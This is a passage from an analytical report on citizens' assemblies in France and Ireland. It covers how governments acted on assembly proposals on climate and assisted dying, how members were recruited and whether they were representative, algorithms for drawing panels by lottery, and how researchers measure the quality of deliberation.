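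These majorities probably overstate how far members agreed. The organizers explained the voting rules only a few hours before the vote, and many members objected to voting by block, because anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject everything grouped with it. Each member had also worked on only about a fifth of the measures and had to take the rest largely on trust. The 63 members who answered a questionnaire rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10 on average. In a last vote, 95 percent supported the final report as a whole (Convention citoyenne pour le climat, 2020).

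Nobody knew whether the package would meet the target. The technical advisers rated the effect of each block on a scale from low to high but did not estimate the combined effect. Members received these ratings only days before they voted. The advisers estimated that all 149 measures would cost roughly €6 billion a year.

### What happened to the carbon tax

The most conspicuous omission was the carbon tax, which had set off the protests. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered the researchers' questionnaire supported raising the tax to limit emissions. The organizers planned to discuss it in a special group on questions that cut across the five themes.

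During the second session, a few members angrily interrupted economists who were presenting the arguments for and against the tax. The members said they had not come to make up for the government's failures on the subject. Giraudet and colleagues report that the convention never took up the issue again. In the last session, 57 percent of the 105 members who voted favored waiting five years before even discussing an increase.

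As the researchers argue, the members showed independence in this episode, since the organizers had wanted the tax on the agenda. A few people also removed from discussion an option that about half the members had supported. The June vote suggests that most members were content with the outcome by then, but they had heard only part of one debate on it.

### Members who did not want a referendum

The prime minister's letter allowed members to recommend a referendum on their proposals. Some of the organizers openly encouraged them to do so, but members voted against a referendum on the ordinary legislative measures by majorities of 60 to 80 percent. Some members argued that voters would not have learned what they had learned. Others expected people to vote for or against Macron whatever the question was. Many also dreaded having to campaign, which they had not agreed to do when they accepted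 the invitation.

They made an exception for two constitutional amendments and for a new crime of "ecocide", the destruction of ecosystems. Macron could have called a referendum on many of the ordinary measures without much difficulty, but a constitutional amendment first needs the agreement of both chambers of parliament, and the opposition controlled the Senate.

### Where the filter was

On 29 June 2020, Macron told the members that he supported 146 of their 149 proposals. He set aside the other three, using what he called "jokers". The first was a 4 percent tax on company dividends to pay for climate measures, which he thought would discourage investment. The second was a change to the preamble of the constitution, which he said would place the protection of nature above civil liberties. The third was the 110 km/h limit, where he recalled his earlier mistake in lowering speed limits.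 *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*, a summary on a German website about citizens' assemblies, describes this last decision as postponed rather than refused. The speed limit was one of the two most obvious reminders of the yellow-vest crisis, and the members had already dropped the other, the carbon tax, themselves.

The three refusals out of 149 proposals understate the filtering, because ministers also reworked many of the others before parliament saw them. They put some into the budget, the Covid-19 recovery plan or decrees, and about 40 into a climate bill that they drafted themselves and submitted in February 2021. In the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, Paula Forteza submitted a written question on behalf of a citizen who complained that the bill only partly took up the convention's conclusions, contrary to Macron's promise.

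The government said that it had implemented 75 proposals and was implementing 71 more, according to Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site. Those figures add up to 146, so the official count did not record any proposal as weakened or dropped. Yet Parliament weakened one in the 2021 budget. Employers could pay staff a tax-free allowance for commuting by bicycle or car-sharing, and the convention mainly asked for it to be extended to all employees. Parliament instead raised the maximum from €400 to €500 a year. The campaign group Réseau Action Climat noted that the allowance still covered fewer than 1 percent of employees.

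The government's assessment estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the required cut in emissions. The High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, thought the true effect would be smaller. Nobody had calculated whether the members' version would have met the target.

Deputies proposed more than 7,000 amendments to the bill, an unusually high number, and the two chambers agreed on a final text on 20 July 2021. Macron had accepted the members' proposal to add the fight against climate change to Article 1 of the constitution, but the plan for a referendum on it had failed two weeks earlier because the chambers could not agree on the wording.

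### Two proposals and what became law

The convention wanted to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes where the train took less than four hours. Members noted that the government had already forbidden civil servants to fly on such routes for official business. They also noted that flying from Paris to Marseille causes 45 times the emissions per passenger of taking the high-speed train.

The law set the limit at two and a half hours and exempted connecting flights. The difference matters because many of the busiest routes fall between the two limits. Paris to Marseille, the members' own example, takes a little over three hours by train.

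The contrast is less stark in the legal text drafted by the convention's lawyers. Their ban applied only where the whole journey by direct train took no longer than flying, counting the time from check-in to leaving the aircraft. The lawyers also warned that a ban could hardly cover passengers changing to an international flight. The exemption for connections therefore addressed a difficulty that the convention's own advisers had raised, but the government chose the shorter time limit itself.

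The group on food proposed a law on ecocide based on nine "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have proposed for processes such as climate change, species loss and fresh water use. A new public authority would monitor these limits, and anyone who severely damaged an ecosystem could face criminal prosecution. Of the 150 members who cast a valid vote, 99 percent approved the proposal, and 63 percent wanted a referendum on it. The report concedes that the proposal would not directly reduce greenhouse gas emissions, which was the task the prime minister had given the convention.

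The 2021 law contains an offense called ecocide, which covers serious damage such as the pollution of a river and carries penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of up to €4.5 million. It is a *délit*, the middle category of offense in French law, but members had asked for a *crime*, the most serious. An official at the environment ministry told reporters that the government had been open about this disagreement. That is fair, but ecocide was not among the three proposals Macron had said he would set aside.

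### The marks of February 2021

The members met again online on the last weekend of February 2021 to grade the government's response out of ten. Parliament had not yet debated the bill, so they judged the bill and the measures already taken. The special committee on the bill had postponed its work so that deputies could hear the members' verdict first. Agnès Catoire, a member from the group on consumption, thanked the committee for this at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale.

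Press accounts of the result differ because the members answered 58 questions. The table shows the votes on the four general questions, as Giraudet and colleagues report them from the convention's data.

| Question | Average mark |
|---|---|
| The government's follow-up on the proposals | 3.3 |
| How far that follow-up would achieve the 40 percent cut in a spirit of social justice | 2.5 |
| The convention's contribution to fighting climate change in France | 6.0 |
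| How far citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life | 7.6 |

Modern Ghana, a news site, reported an "overall mark" of 3.7. The themes of food, transport, and work and production each received that mark, but no general question did. Some outlets led with the 2.5, which was the mark for a narrower question than whether the government had kept its word.

About 20 members repeatedly gave zero, even for proposals that the convention's advisers thought the government had largely followed, so some were probably protesting. These zeros do not explain the low result. If 20 of the 96 valid marks on the first question were zeros, the others still averaged only about 4.2.

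Members rated the government's response on air travel 2.8 and its response on ecocide 2.7. They gave their highest mark, 6.1, to the plan to amend Article 1 of the constitution, but that plan collapsed in July.

### The convention on the end of life

CESE, the advisory council of unions, employers and associations that had hosted the first convention, also ran the second, which began in December 2022. Its subject, assisted dying, was much closer to the moral questions that the Irish assemblies had considered. Since 2016, French law had let doctors sedate some dying patients until death, but it allowed neither assisted suicide, in which the patient takes a lethal substance, nor euthanasia, in which someone else administers it.

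The prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked whether the framework for end-of-life care suited the different situations people encountered or needed changes. Her question did not mention assisted dying, which left members free to spend much of their time on palliative care, the treatment of pain and distress in people who are seriously ill. The 184 members met for nine three-day sessions, ending in April 2023.

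Members agreed almost unanimously that palliative care was too scarce and needed more money and staff. They did not agree on assisted dying, and the organizers did not try to make them. In the final votes, 75.6 percent favored some form of assisted dying. Of these, a larger group would have let patients choose between assisted suicide and euthanasia, while a smaller one wanted euthanasia only as an exception.

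The final report set out the minority's reasons at length alongside the majority's. Opponents argued that doctors often failed to apply the 2016 law and that many patients did not know about it, so France should make it work before going further. They feared that old, disabled or isolated people would feel pressure to ask for death, and that the change would damage the relationship between patients and those who care for them.

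Members approved the report with 92 percent of the vote. If roughly the same people voted on assisted dying and on the report, about two-thirds of those who had not supported assisted dying voted for a report that recommended it. They could do so without changing their minds because the report included their objections in terms they recognized.

### Three years to a law

Macron received the members in April 2023 and asked the government to prepare a bill by the end of the summer. The government presented it in April 2024, and deputies were still debating it in June when he dissolved the National Assembly. In March 2025, Olivier Falorni, a centrist deputy who had campaigned on the issue for years, introduced a new bill on assisted dying. Parliament dealt with palliative care in a separate bill.

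The palliative-care bill caused little conflict over principle. Deputies passed it unanimously in February 2026, although they removed an enforceable right to such care because they feared lawsuits, according to Tahiti Infos' *Fin de vie* (2026). Falorni's bill divided the National Assembly more at each reading. The first three results come from Boursorama's *Fin de vie* (2026) and the last from Vidal's *La proposition de loi sur l'aide à mourir définitivement adoptée* (2026).

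| National Assembly vote | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 305 | 199 | 106 |
| February 2026 | 299 | 226 | 73 |
| June 2026 | 295 | 232 | 63 |
| July 2026 (final) | 291 | 241 | 50 |

The Senate rejected the bill three times, and a joint committee of the two chambers failed to find a compromise (Xinhua, *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi*, 2026). The National Assembly then used its power to pass the bill alone. In the final vote, 55 percent of the deputies who voted for or against supported it, well below the three-quarters support in the convention.

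The law applies to adults who are French or settled in France and who have a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase. They must be able to express a free and informed wish. Their suffering must resist treatment, or be unbearable to them if they have chosen to refuse or stop treatment. Psychological suffering alone does not qualify. A doctor decides after consulting other professionals, and the patient must then wait at least two days before confirming the request.

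Patients must take the substance themselves unless they are physically unable to, in which case a doctor or nurse may administer it. During the second reading, deputies narrowly voted to let every patient choose between the two methods, as the larger group in the convention had wanted, but reversed this after several colleagues threatened to withdraw their support. The law therefore adopts the principle the convention endorsed, but with the method that the principle's more cautious supporters preferred.

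Sébastien Lecornu, by then prime minister, took the unusual step of referring the law to the Constitutional Council himself. The Council upheld it on 14 August 2026 with three reservations, listed in La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*. Private institutions may refuse to take part if the practice clearly conflicts with their mission and local patients have an alternative. Pharmacists may refuse to prepare the substance. For adults under legal guardianship, the doctor must take the guardian's observations into account. RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026) quotes Macron as saying the decision completed "an exemplary democratic debate".

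He signed the law on 18 August, according to Entrevue's *Fin de vie* (2026), but nobody could use it yet in early December. The health minister, Stéphanie Rist, had promised the necessary decrees for January 2027. The national health authority published its guidance on 18 November (Dervieux, *Droit à l'aide à mourir, mode d'emploi*, 2026). Robillard's *Un projet de décret détaille la procédure d'aide à mourir* (2026) described a draft decree on 2 December. Under the draft, the doctor contacts specialist teams if a patient wants palliative care, and closes the request for assisted dying if that care is unavailable.

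The palliative-care law, formally in force since May, also still lacked its implementing decrees. According to Boursorama's *Loi soins palliatifs*, Annie Vidal, the deputy who wrote the law, told the government that the two laws had to advance together for patients to have a free and informed choice. The minority in the convention had worried about much the same thing.

### A package and a single question

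The climate convention gave the government 149 separate proposals, and ministers could adopt a weaker version of any of them and still count it as a success. That was harder with assisted dying. Parliament could narrow the conditions, and did, but it had to decide whether to allow the practice at all. The climate law nevertheless took only 13 months from the final report, while the assisted-dying law took 39. An early election caused part of that delay. The rest came largely from deputies and senators who opposed assisted dying on principle, and the convention had given them no reason to think they were mistaken.

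The two conventions also treated disagreement differently. Giraudet and colleagues observed that facilitators at the climate convention avoided conflict and preferred seeking consensus to holding interim votes. Politicians could learn little from the 95 percent support for its final report about which measures members doubted, or why. The end-of-life convention's report showed parliament how large the minority was and what it feared, and the same fears about vulnerable patients and scarce palliative care came up at every reading. Deputies could have learned of these fears without the report, because opponents outside the convention had been voicing them for years.

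It is also hard to say how much the second convention contributed to the law. A senator had introduced the first assisted dying bill in 1978, and the issue became one of the main promises of Macron's second term. As in Ireland, the assembly may have given politicians the confidence to act on a change that already had wide support. But the Irish government put its abortion proposal to voters within about a year, while in France the National Assembly's majority for assisted dying shrank with every vote, and the law passed over the Senate's objections.

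## Recruitment data: whom the assemblies represented

The Irish and French assemblies claimed to speak for the public because their members resembled it. Organizers matched members to the population on a few traits such as age and region, but people of the same age and region can disagree about abortion. For the Irish abortion assembly and the French climate convention, researchers also compared members' opinions with those of the public.

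### From phone numbers to members

*Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for each stage of recruitment. The polling firm Harris Interactive generated 300,000 phone numbers at random, then spent four weeks in late summer 2019 calling and texting.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Working numbers contacted | 96,500 |
| Picked up or answered a text | 11,400 |
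| Expressed interest in taking part | 4,100 |
| Selected, including 41 substitutes | 191 |
| Still available just before the first session | 175 |
| Summoned | 165 |
| Turned up | 159 |

Only about 4 percent of the working phone numbers led to someone willing to take part. Most of the others produced no response, and nobody knows whether the subject put people off or they ignore strangers. Of the eligible people who did respond, about six in ten declined, mainly because of the time required. The organizers offered a daily allowance, compensation for lost pay, childcare and a letter to each member's employer, but people with few qualifications were still especially likely to refuse.

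The quotas covered sex, age, occupation, education, region and type of settlement, but the organizers did not meet them exactly. About half of the population has no baccalauréat, the diploma awarded at the end of secondary school, but only 41 percent of members at the first session had none. The Paris region had 18 percent of the population and 25 percent of the members. Recruiters found two people in deep poverty through a charity, since random calls were unlikely to reach them.

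Other countries recruit differently. In Ireland, recruiters for the abortion assembly knocked on doors. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so organizers must first choose which towns to draw names from. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares algorithms for this step using data from the national assembly on nutrition. All these methods depend on people agreeing to take part.

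### How volunteers can differ from everyone else

Suppose half the public favors a reform, half opposes it, and the organizers invite 20,000 people. If supporters accept at a rate of 6 percent and opponents at 3 percent, 600 supporters and 300 opponents will volunteer. A fair lottery for 99 seats would then choose, on average, 66 supporters and 33 opponents. The overall acceptance rate would be 4.5 percent, close to the French figure.

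Age quotas may not correct this. If the reform is equally popular at every age, and supporters are always twice as likely as opponents to accept, two-thirds of the volunteers in each age group will be supporters, so changing the mix of ages on the panel won't change its share of supporters.

Age quotas help a little when age predicts opinion. Suppose 70 percent of the younger half of the population and 30 percent of the older half favor the reform. With the same acceptance rates, supporters would make up 82 percent of the younger volunteers and 46 percent of the older ones. A panel with equal numbers from each half would be 64 percent supporters on average, compared with 67 percent without a quota.

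A larger panel reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to self-selection. If members are drawn at random from an evenly divided public, the share of supporters has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points on a panel of 99 and 1.6 points on a panel of 1,000. With self-selection at the rates in the example, two-thirds of the larger panel would still be supporters.

### Choosing a panel from the volunteers

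Organizers can usually form many different panels that meet their quotas from the same pool of volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm for choosing among these panels in *Nature* in 2021. In principle, it lists every panel of the right size that meets all the quotas, then gives each one a probability of being drawn in the lottery. A volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include that person. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the lowest chance any volunteer has is as high as possible.

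For example, suppose a pool of seven people contains three women with degrees, two men without degrees, one woman without a degree and one man with a degree. The panel has two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and also one person with a degree and one without. Seven possible panels meet the quotas. Six pair a woman who has a degree with a man who does not, and the seventh pairs the woman without a degree with the man who has one.

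If the organizers picked one of the seven panels at random, the last two people would each have a one-in-seven chance of being selected. The algorithm raises their panel's probability, and so their own chance, to 25 percent. The table assumes that the algorithm divides the other 75 percent evenly among the remaining six panels.

| Volunteers | All seven panels equally likely | Lowest chance raised as far as possible |
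|---|---|---|
| Each of three women with degrees | 29% | 25% |
| Each of two men without degrees | 43% | 37.5% |
| Woman without a degree | 14% | 25% |
| Man with a degree | 14% | 25% |

No lottery can give everyone more than a 25 percent chance, because four women are competing for one seat. The two men without degrees have a better chance because the man with a degree can serve only with the woman who has no degree.

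A real pool of several hundred volunteers has far too many valid panels to list, so the software starts with a few, finds the best lottery over them, and looks for another panel that would improve that lottery. It repeats this until no such panel exists. Flanigan and Volić explain that a lottery over a fairly small number of panels can always achieve the best possible chances. A later refinement produces a list of equally likely panels that organizers can publish before the draw.

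De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that using only a few panels has the drawback that some people are almost always or never selected together. In the example, four of the seven panels are enough to give everyone a 25 percent chance of being selected, but some men and women who could validly serve together never would.

Their own algorithm makes every valid panel equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing people at random, discarding any panel that breaks a quota, and trying again, but the algorithm is fast enough to use. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to have a wider mix of combined traits, such as age together with education. When the researchers removed one set of quotas, its panels were also more likely to meet those quotas by chance. The drawback is that individuals' chances of selection are less equal, as the first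 column of the table shows. A second version of the algorithm keeps these chances close to a chosen target and makes the draw as random as possible within that limit.

Unequal chances of selection also give people a reason to lie. If people without degrees make up 10 percent of the pool but must fill half the seats, each of them has nine times a graduate's chance. A graduate would therefore be much more likely to be selected if she hid her degree. Flanigan and Volić give this as another reason to keep chances as equal as possible.

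These tools are already widely used. Panelot, a free website run by the developers of several of the algorithms, selected 1,071 panels in 2024 and 2025. The OECD counted fewer in over four decades, so either its count misses many small panels or Panelot's total includes trial runs.

Even a lottery that gave each of the 900 volunteers in the earlier example an equal chance would on average produce a panel of two-thirds supporters. Researchers have proposed adjusting for how likely different kinds of people are to accept an invitation. But organizers would have to estimate that likelihood, which is hard when it depends on traits they never recorded.

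### Members who drop out

Some members drop out between selection and the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 22 Canadian and three American assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often than others. Quotas often exist to secure seats for these same groups.

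Organizers commonly choose a complete spare panel, or recruit extra people from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead use past data to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. Their algorithm simulates many possible sets of dropouts and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assembly data, it restored the quotas better than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates.

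The algorithm assumes that members drop out independently, but a snowstorm, for example, could keep everyone in one region at home. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, do not make this assumption. They choose a larger initial panel that should hold up even under the worst pattern of dropouts within a set margin of the estimates. They also keep each volunteer's chance of selection within chosen limits, whereas the earlier method often guaranteed some people a place. They found that preparing for too extreme a case was usually worse than not preparing enough.

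Attendance also matters after an assembly has begun. At the French climate convention, 104 people took part in every session and another 56 in only some, according to Giraudet and colleagues. In Ireland, organizers recruited 24 more members over the five weekends on abortion. People who joined late had missed some of the presentations and discussion.

### Opinion in the Irish assembly

The organizers did not let researchers ask members about abortion until the third weekend, so there is no direct record of what members thought about it when they arrived. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) compared members' answers from the third and later weekends with those of 1,029 adults polled by telephone in February and March 2017.

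| | For change | Undecided or no answer | Against change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, start of third weekend | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Members, end of fifth weekend | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Public | 38% | 39% | 23% |

Farrell and colleagues report that 62 percent of both members and the public favored change, but they calculated the two figures differently. The figure for members includes the undecided, while the figure for the public matches the share among only those who said how they would vote. Among people who took a side, 87 percent of members favored change, compared with 62 percent of the public.

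Differences in question wording may explain part of this gap. Members said whether the constitutional position on abortion should stay the same. Poll respondents said how they would vote on removing the "right to life of an unborn child". Someone who wanted an exception only for rape could favor change on the first question and oppose removal on the second.

Members and the public were also asked, in the same words, whether the constitution in its current form should be changed. The question did not mention abortion, but answers to the two questions were strongly related. On the first morning of the assembly, 53 percent of the members who answered agreed, almost the same as the 52 percent in the later poll. But only 5 percent of members disagreed, compared with 22 percent of the public. That was four of the 75 members who answered. A random sample of that size would be expected to include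 about 16 people who disagreed, and would include four or fewer less than once in a thousand draws.

On this measure, the assembly began with about the right share of people who wanted change, but too many who were undecided and far too few who were opposed. Farrell and colleagues suspect that people with conservative views felt out of step with the media coverage, which was growing as recruiters went door to door. They could not test this explanation because they had no data on the people who refused. Recruiters also excluded anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's subjects or planned to, which may have discouraged others with firm views.

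Most of the later movement came from undecided members, who shifted toward liberalization. Members without a degree were more likely than graduates to change their minds. The data cannot show whether members were persuaded by what they learned or went along with the majority. Conformity is harder to rule out because the shortage of opponents must have left many undecided members at tables where nobody defended the existing law.

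Even so, the skew alone probably did not decide the vote on abortion on request. Suppose 23 percent of members had been opponents, as in the poll, instead of 9 percent, and all of them had voted against abortion on request. If the other members had still voted in the same proportions, support would have fallen from 64 percent to about 54 percent. This rough calculation ignores any effect the extra opponents might have had on the undecided.

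The assembly reached the same conclusion as the voters, as Farrell and colleagues emphasize, but by a wider margin. By the end, 94 percent of the members who took a side favored changing the constitutional position on abortion, while 66 percent of voters approved the amendment in 2018.

### The recruitment breach of 2018

The same assembly later had a more straightforward recruitment failure. A recruiter found the seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of approaching people at random. This breach came to light after the abortion votes.

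The breach exposed a weakness in the usual evidence of representativeness. Seven acquaintances of a recruiter can have the right ages, sexes and home regions, so a comparison with the census would not reveal the breach. Someone has to check how the recruiter found each person, especially replacements, whom recruiters may have to find quickly to fill a particular gap in the quotas.

### Opinion in the French climate convention

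Members of the climate convention were closer to the public. Fabre and colleagues found that members and other French people had similar views on how severe climate change would be and whether lifestyles had to change. Members were somewhat more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, more likely to want France to lead the fight against it, and much more likely to blame lobbies for obstructing action. They rated most climate policies more favorably than the public did, but the two groups ranked the policies in a similar order. A majority of the public supported every convention proposal in the survey except the lower speed limit on motorways.

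The members answered these questions on the first day of the convention in October 2019, when they already knew their task was to cut emissions. The researchers surveyed the public in the spring and autumn of 2020, after the pandemic had begun. Some of the differences could therefore reflect the setting or the date. To reduce this problem, the researchers also asked about general values, and found that members trusted other people more than the public did. People with more trust may plausibly be more willing to spend several weekends with strangers, and none of the quotas covered trust.

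The political balance of the convention is less certain. Giraudet and colleagues say members' political leanings matched the public's fairly well. But Fabre and colleagues, who analyzed the same surveys, had no information on how members voted or where they placed themselves on a left-right scale, so the match must be based on narrower questions.

Only some members thought it was their job to represent the public. When researchers asked 116 of them at the first session whom they would speak for, 36 percent said only themselves, 22 percent said themselves and people like them, 21 percent said particular causes, and 19 percent said the wider public. An assembly does not need each member to speak for everyone if the group has the right mix of people. This makes recruitment more important, because members who speak for themselves will not make up for missing views.

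### Quotas on opinions

Organizers can also select members directly by opinion. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, included attitudes to climate change among its quotas. The British assembly on Brexit in 2017 asked volunteers how they had voted in the referendum. Farrell and colleagues say the Irish abortion assembly's lack of a similar quota was arguably a shortcoming that future assemblies could correct.

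To set a quota for opinions, organizers need a measure of opinion in the population. According to Fabre and colleagues, the French organizers decided against such a quota partly because no source measures climate attitudes as reliably as the census measures age or occupation. The organizers of the Brexit assembly had an official referendum result, though it covered only people who had voted. In Ireland, a quota based on the 2017 poll would have given about 37 seats to supporters of repeal, 23 to opponents and 39 to people who did not know or would not say, but a poll with different wording would have produced different numbers.

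Recruiters also cannot verify people's opinions the way they can verify their ages. If one side is short of volunteers, a campaigner on the other side can improve her chances of selection by pretending to belong to it. Even if everyone is honest, the opponents who accept an invitation may be milder or more trusting than those who refuse. An opinion quota could therefore give opponents half the seats in the earlier example without making them typical of opponents in general.

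The choice of question matters too. Balancing an assembly on whether climate change is serious would not balance it on the carbon tax. Whoever writes the question, possibly the commissioning body, decides which disagreement the assembly will reproduce.

These difficulties are greatest for broad subjects such as climate policy, which involve many separate disagreements. In the Irish case, one disagreement mattered far more than the rest, and even an inaccurate quota would probably have helped. If a poll had understated opposition by ten points, a quota based on it would still have given opponents 13 percent of the seats, more than the 9 percent recorded at the third weekend.

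### The case against claiming to represent the public

*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) argues that supporters should stop justifying mini-publics by their representativeness. The median mini-public in the OECD database had 40 members, and three-quarters had fewer than 78. If 60 percent of the population favors a policy, a random sample of 40 can easily show anything from 45 to 75 percent support. National assemblies are larger but still small, and they also have low acceptance rates and incomplete population lists.

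A less familiar objection is that members influence one another. Pollsters can calculate a margin of error because each person answers separately. If a persuasive speaker sways the whole room, 99 votes are closer to a single trial of the process than to 99 independent pieces of evidence about what an informed public would decide. Several assemblies would have to consider the same question separately to show how much the result varies. Spada and Peixoto favor such parallel assemblies in principle but acknowledge that cost is a serious obstacle.

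Some practitioners try to compensate for an unrepresentative sample by requiring a supermajority. This protects against chance imbalances but not against self-selection. In an unbiased panel of 99 drawn from an evenly split public, support would reach 60 percent only about one time in forty. In the panel with two-thirds supporters, it would usually reach 60 percent before deliberation began.

Defenders reply that the alternatives are more skewed. Members of parliament are typically older, wealthier, better educated and more likely to be male than their voters. Public consultations attract people who already care about the subject, and have no quotas to correct the imbalance. The climate convention's website, for example, received about 3,400 contributions from self-selected members of the public. An assembly with a known skew is probably an improvement if a government would otherwise rely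 on such a consultation.

The comparison with parliament is weaker, because a parliament does not get its authority from resembling the population. Voters choose its members and can later remove them, but people outside an assembly can do neither. Spada and Peixoto therefore propose more modest justifications. An assembly can include groups that existing institutions leave out, or make it harder for organized minorities to dominate a decision. The second justification fits the Irish assembly fairly well, since it excluded campaigners from both sides. Its supporters could not claim that its members held the same range of views on abortion as the country.

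## Recordings, questionnaires and experiments: how well members deliberated

How representative an assembly is does not determine how well its members discuss a question. Researchers have used recordings and members' ratings to judge the quality of the discussion, and surveys and experiments to judge its effect on opinion.

### Scoring what people say

The best-known method of scoring recordings is the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists designed for parliamentary debates. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Discourse Quality Index (DQI)*, tell coders to score each contribution separately in seven categories and justify every decision. Steiner (2012), in *Newest version of Discourse Quality Index (DQI)*, describes changes that made the index usable in experiments with ordinary citizens.

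Much of the scoring concerns "demands", statements about what should or should not be done. Coders record whether the speaker gave a reason for the demand. A reason with no concrete link to the demand counts as "inferior", and one with a clear link counts as "qualified". Coders also note whether the speaker ignored an opposing argument, played it down, answered it neutrally or acknowledged its value.

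Suppose a member of an assembly on abortion opens a discussion by saying that abortion should be legal up to 12 weeks because this is the twenty-first century. Another member replies that she has a point about the age of the law, and that no woman should go to prison, but that the ban should stay because a fetus at ten weeks is already a human life and the law should protect it. A coder might score them like this:

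| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a demand | yes | yes |
| Reason for the demand | inferior | qualified |
| Treatment of the opposing argument | none yet to answer | acknowledges its value |

The second speaker scores higher, but her score is not evidence that the ban is right. The first speaker may have excellent reasons she did not mention. The scores would also be the same if the second speaker were wrong about a fact of fetal development, because coders judge whether a reason supports the demand, not whether it is true.

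In the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, researchers applied the index to recordings of small-group discussions from the country's first national assembly. The assembly had a broad task, to agree on a vision for Scotland, and moved online partway through because of the pandemic. Members stayed on the subject and rarely quarreled, but they gave a qualified reason for only 6 percent of their demands.

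| | In-person weekends | Online weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Demands with no reason given | 41% | 26% |
| How often facilitators asked for a reason | 7% | 19% |

Members gave more reasons when facilitators asked for them, although most of the extra reasons were inferior ones. Over the whole assembly, facilitators asked members for a reason only 12 percent of the time and put forward a new idea 31 percent of the time. The move online probably did not cause the improvement in scores. By then members knew each other better, and they were now writing recommendations, for which the organizers wanted reasons. The researchers had also been sending their findings to the organizers during the assembly, and this feedback may have contributed to the improvement.

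Over 70 percent of members said they understood and trusted the speakers, but only 3 percent of contributions to the discussions referred to an expert's opinion. Members mostly drew on their own experience. The long pause during the pandemic probably made them less likely to refer to the experts. Some of the evidence may still have influenced them, since people can use a fact without naming the speaker they heard it from.

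Members scored better on answering other people's arguments, at least toward the end. In each of the first five weekends, they ignored more than 22 percent of opposing arguments and played down between a third and a half. In the sixth, when they were drafting and voting, they acknowledged the value of over 55 percent of them. Most of the facilitators interviewed still thought members had not been challenged enough. One organizer accepted that the assembly was weak at examining evidence rigorously, but thought strangers had held very good conversations about emotive and complex subjects.

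A few people did much of the talking, and some members said nothing for entire sessions. Those who spoke most often also made longer contributions, and longer contributions tended to contain better reasons. This gave talkative members an advantage in persuading the others, whether or not they had the better case.

### The Irish assembly and the parliamentary committee

In Ireland, a citizens' assembly and a parliamentary committee considered abortion within a year of each other, which allowed a rarer comparison. Suiter, Farrell, Harris and Murphy, in *Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* (2022), compared the plenary sessions of both bodies. They measured "cognitive complexity", a concept from psychology for how far a speaker distinguishes several sides of a question and connects them. Someone who says that a fetus matters more as it develops, and that a ban also puts some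 women in danger, shows more of it than someone who says only that abortion is killing or only that it is a woman's right.

The researchers expected deliberation to produce arguments that covered more aspects of the issue and were more accommodating of other positions, especially in the assembly. They found that its members showed a deeper and more complex grasp of the subject. At the committee, both politicians and experts adapted how they spoke to a more adversarial and strategic setting. Because the experts had no seats to defend, this suggests that the setting affects how people argue, and that the assembly's advantage did not come only from having ordinary citizens as members.

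However, complexity is an imperfect sign of good thinking. A politician who has considered abortion for thirty years may express a firm and well-founded view in one plain sentence, while a member who has just heard four experts may list every consideration without weighing any of them. The two kinds of plenary also had different purposes, as assembly members used theirs to ask experts questions and report back from their tables, while committee members were speaking in front of their voters and rivals.

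A more serious limitation is that most of the assembly's discussion took place outside the plenaries. Suiter explains in *Embedding Deliberation in the Political Process* that members sat at round tables of eight, each with a facilitator and a note-taker, and that the media and other observers left the room while the tables talked. If anyone interrupted, sulked or gave in to a louder neighbor, it most likely happened there. The comparison supports the claim that members spoke with more nuance than politicians did in public, but it doesn't show how members treated one another at the tables.

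### What members reported

The evidence about discussions at the tables comes from the members themselves. Farrell and Suiter surveyed them after every weekend and passed the results to the organizers. According to Suiter, most members felt they had plenty of chances to speak, could raise their views freely and had their views respected by others. On some weekends they were slightly less sure that nobody had tried to dominate.

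Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived discourse quality in the Irish Citizens' Assembly deliberations on abortion*, examined how answers varied among members over the five weekends. Less educated members were the most satisfied with their access to the conversation. One would expect the opposite if confident graduates had been crowding everyone else out. But less educated members may have expected to be ignored and been pleasantly surprised, while graduates may be more used to having a chance to speak.

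Ratings on the same measure rose over time, particularly among the "pro-life" members. That is encouraging, since they had the most reason to feel outnumbered. But only 6 to 9 percent of members opposed any change to the constitutional position on abortion. In an assembly of 99, that is six to nine people, so one or two of them could noticeably move their average.

If nine of the 99 members opposed change and the organizers seated everyone at random in groups of eight, about 45 percent of tables would have had no opponent, and an opponent would have been the only one at her table more than half the time. With 23 opponents, matching their share in the public poll, only about 11 percent of tables would have had none. But the organizers changed the tables every weekend, so even with nine opponents, only about 3 percent of the other members would have gone through all five weekends without sharing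 a table with one.

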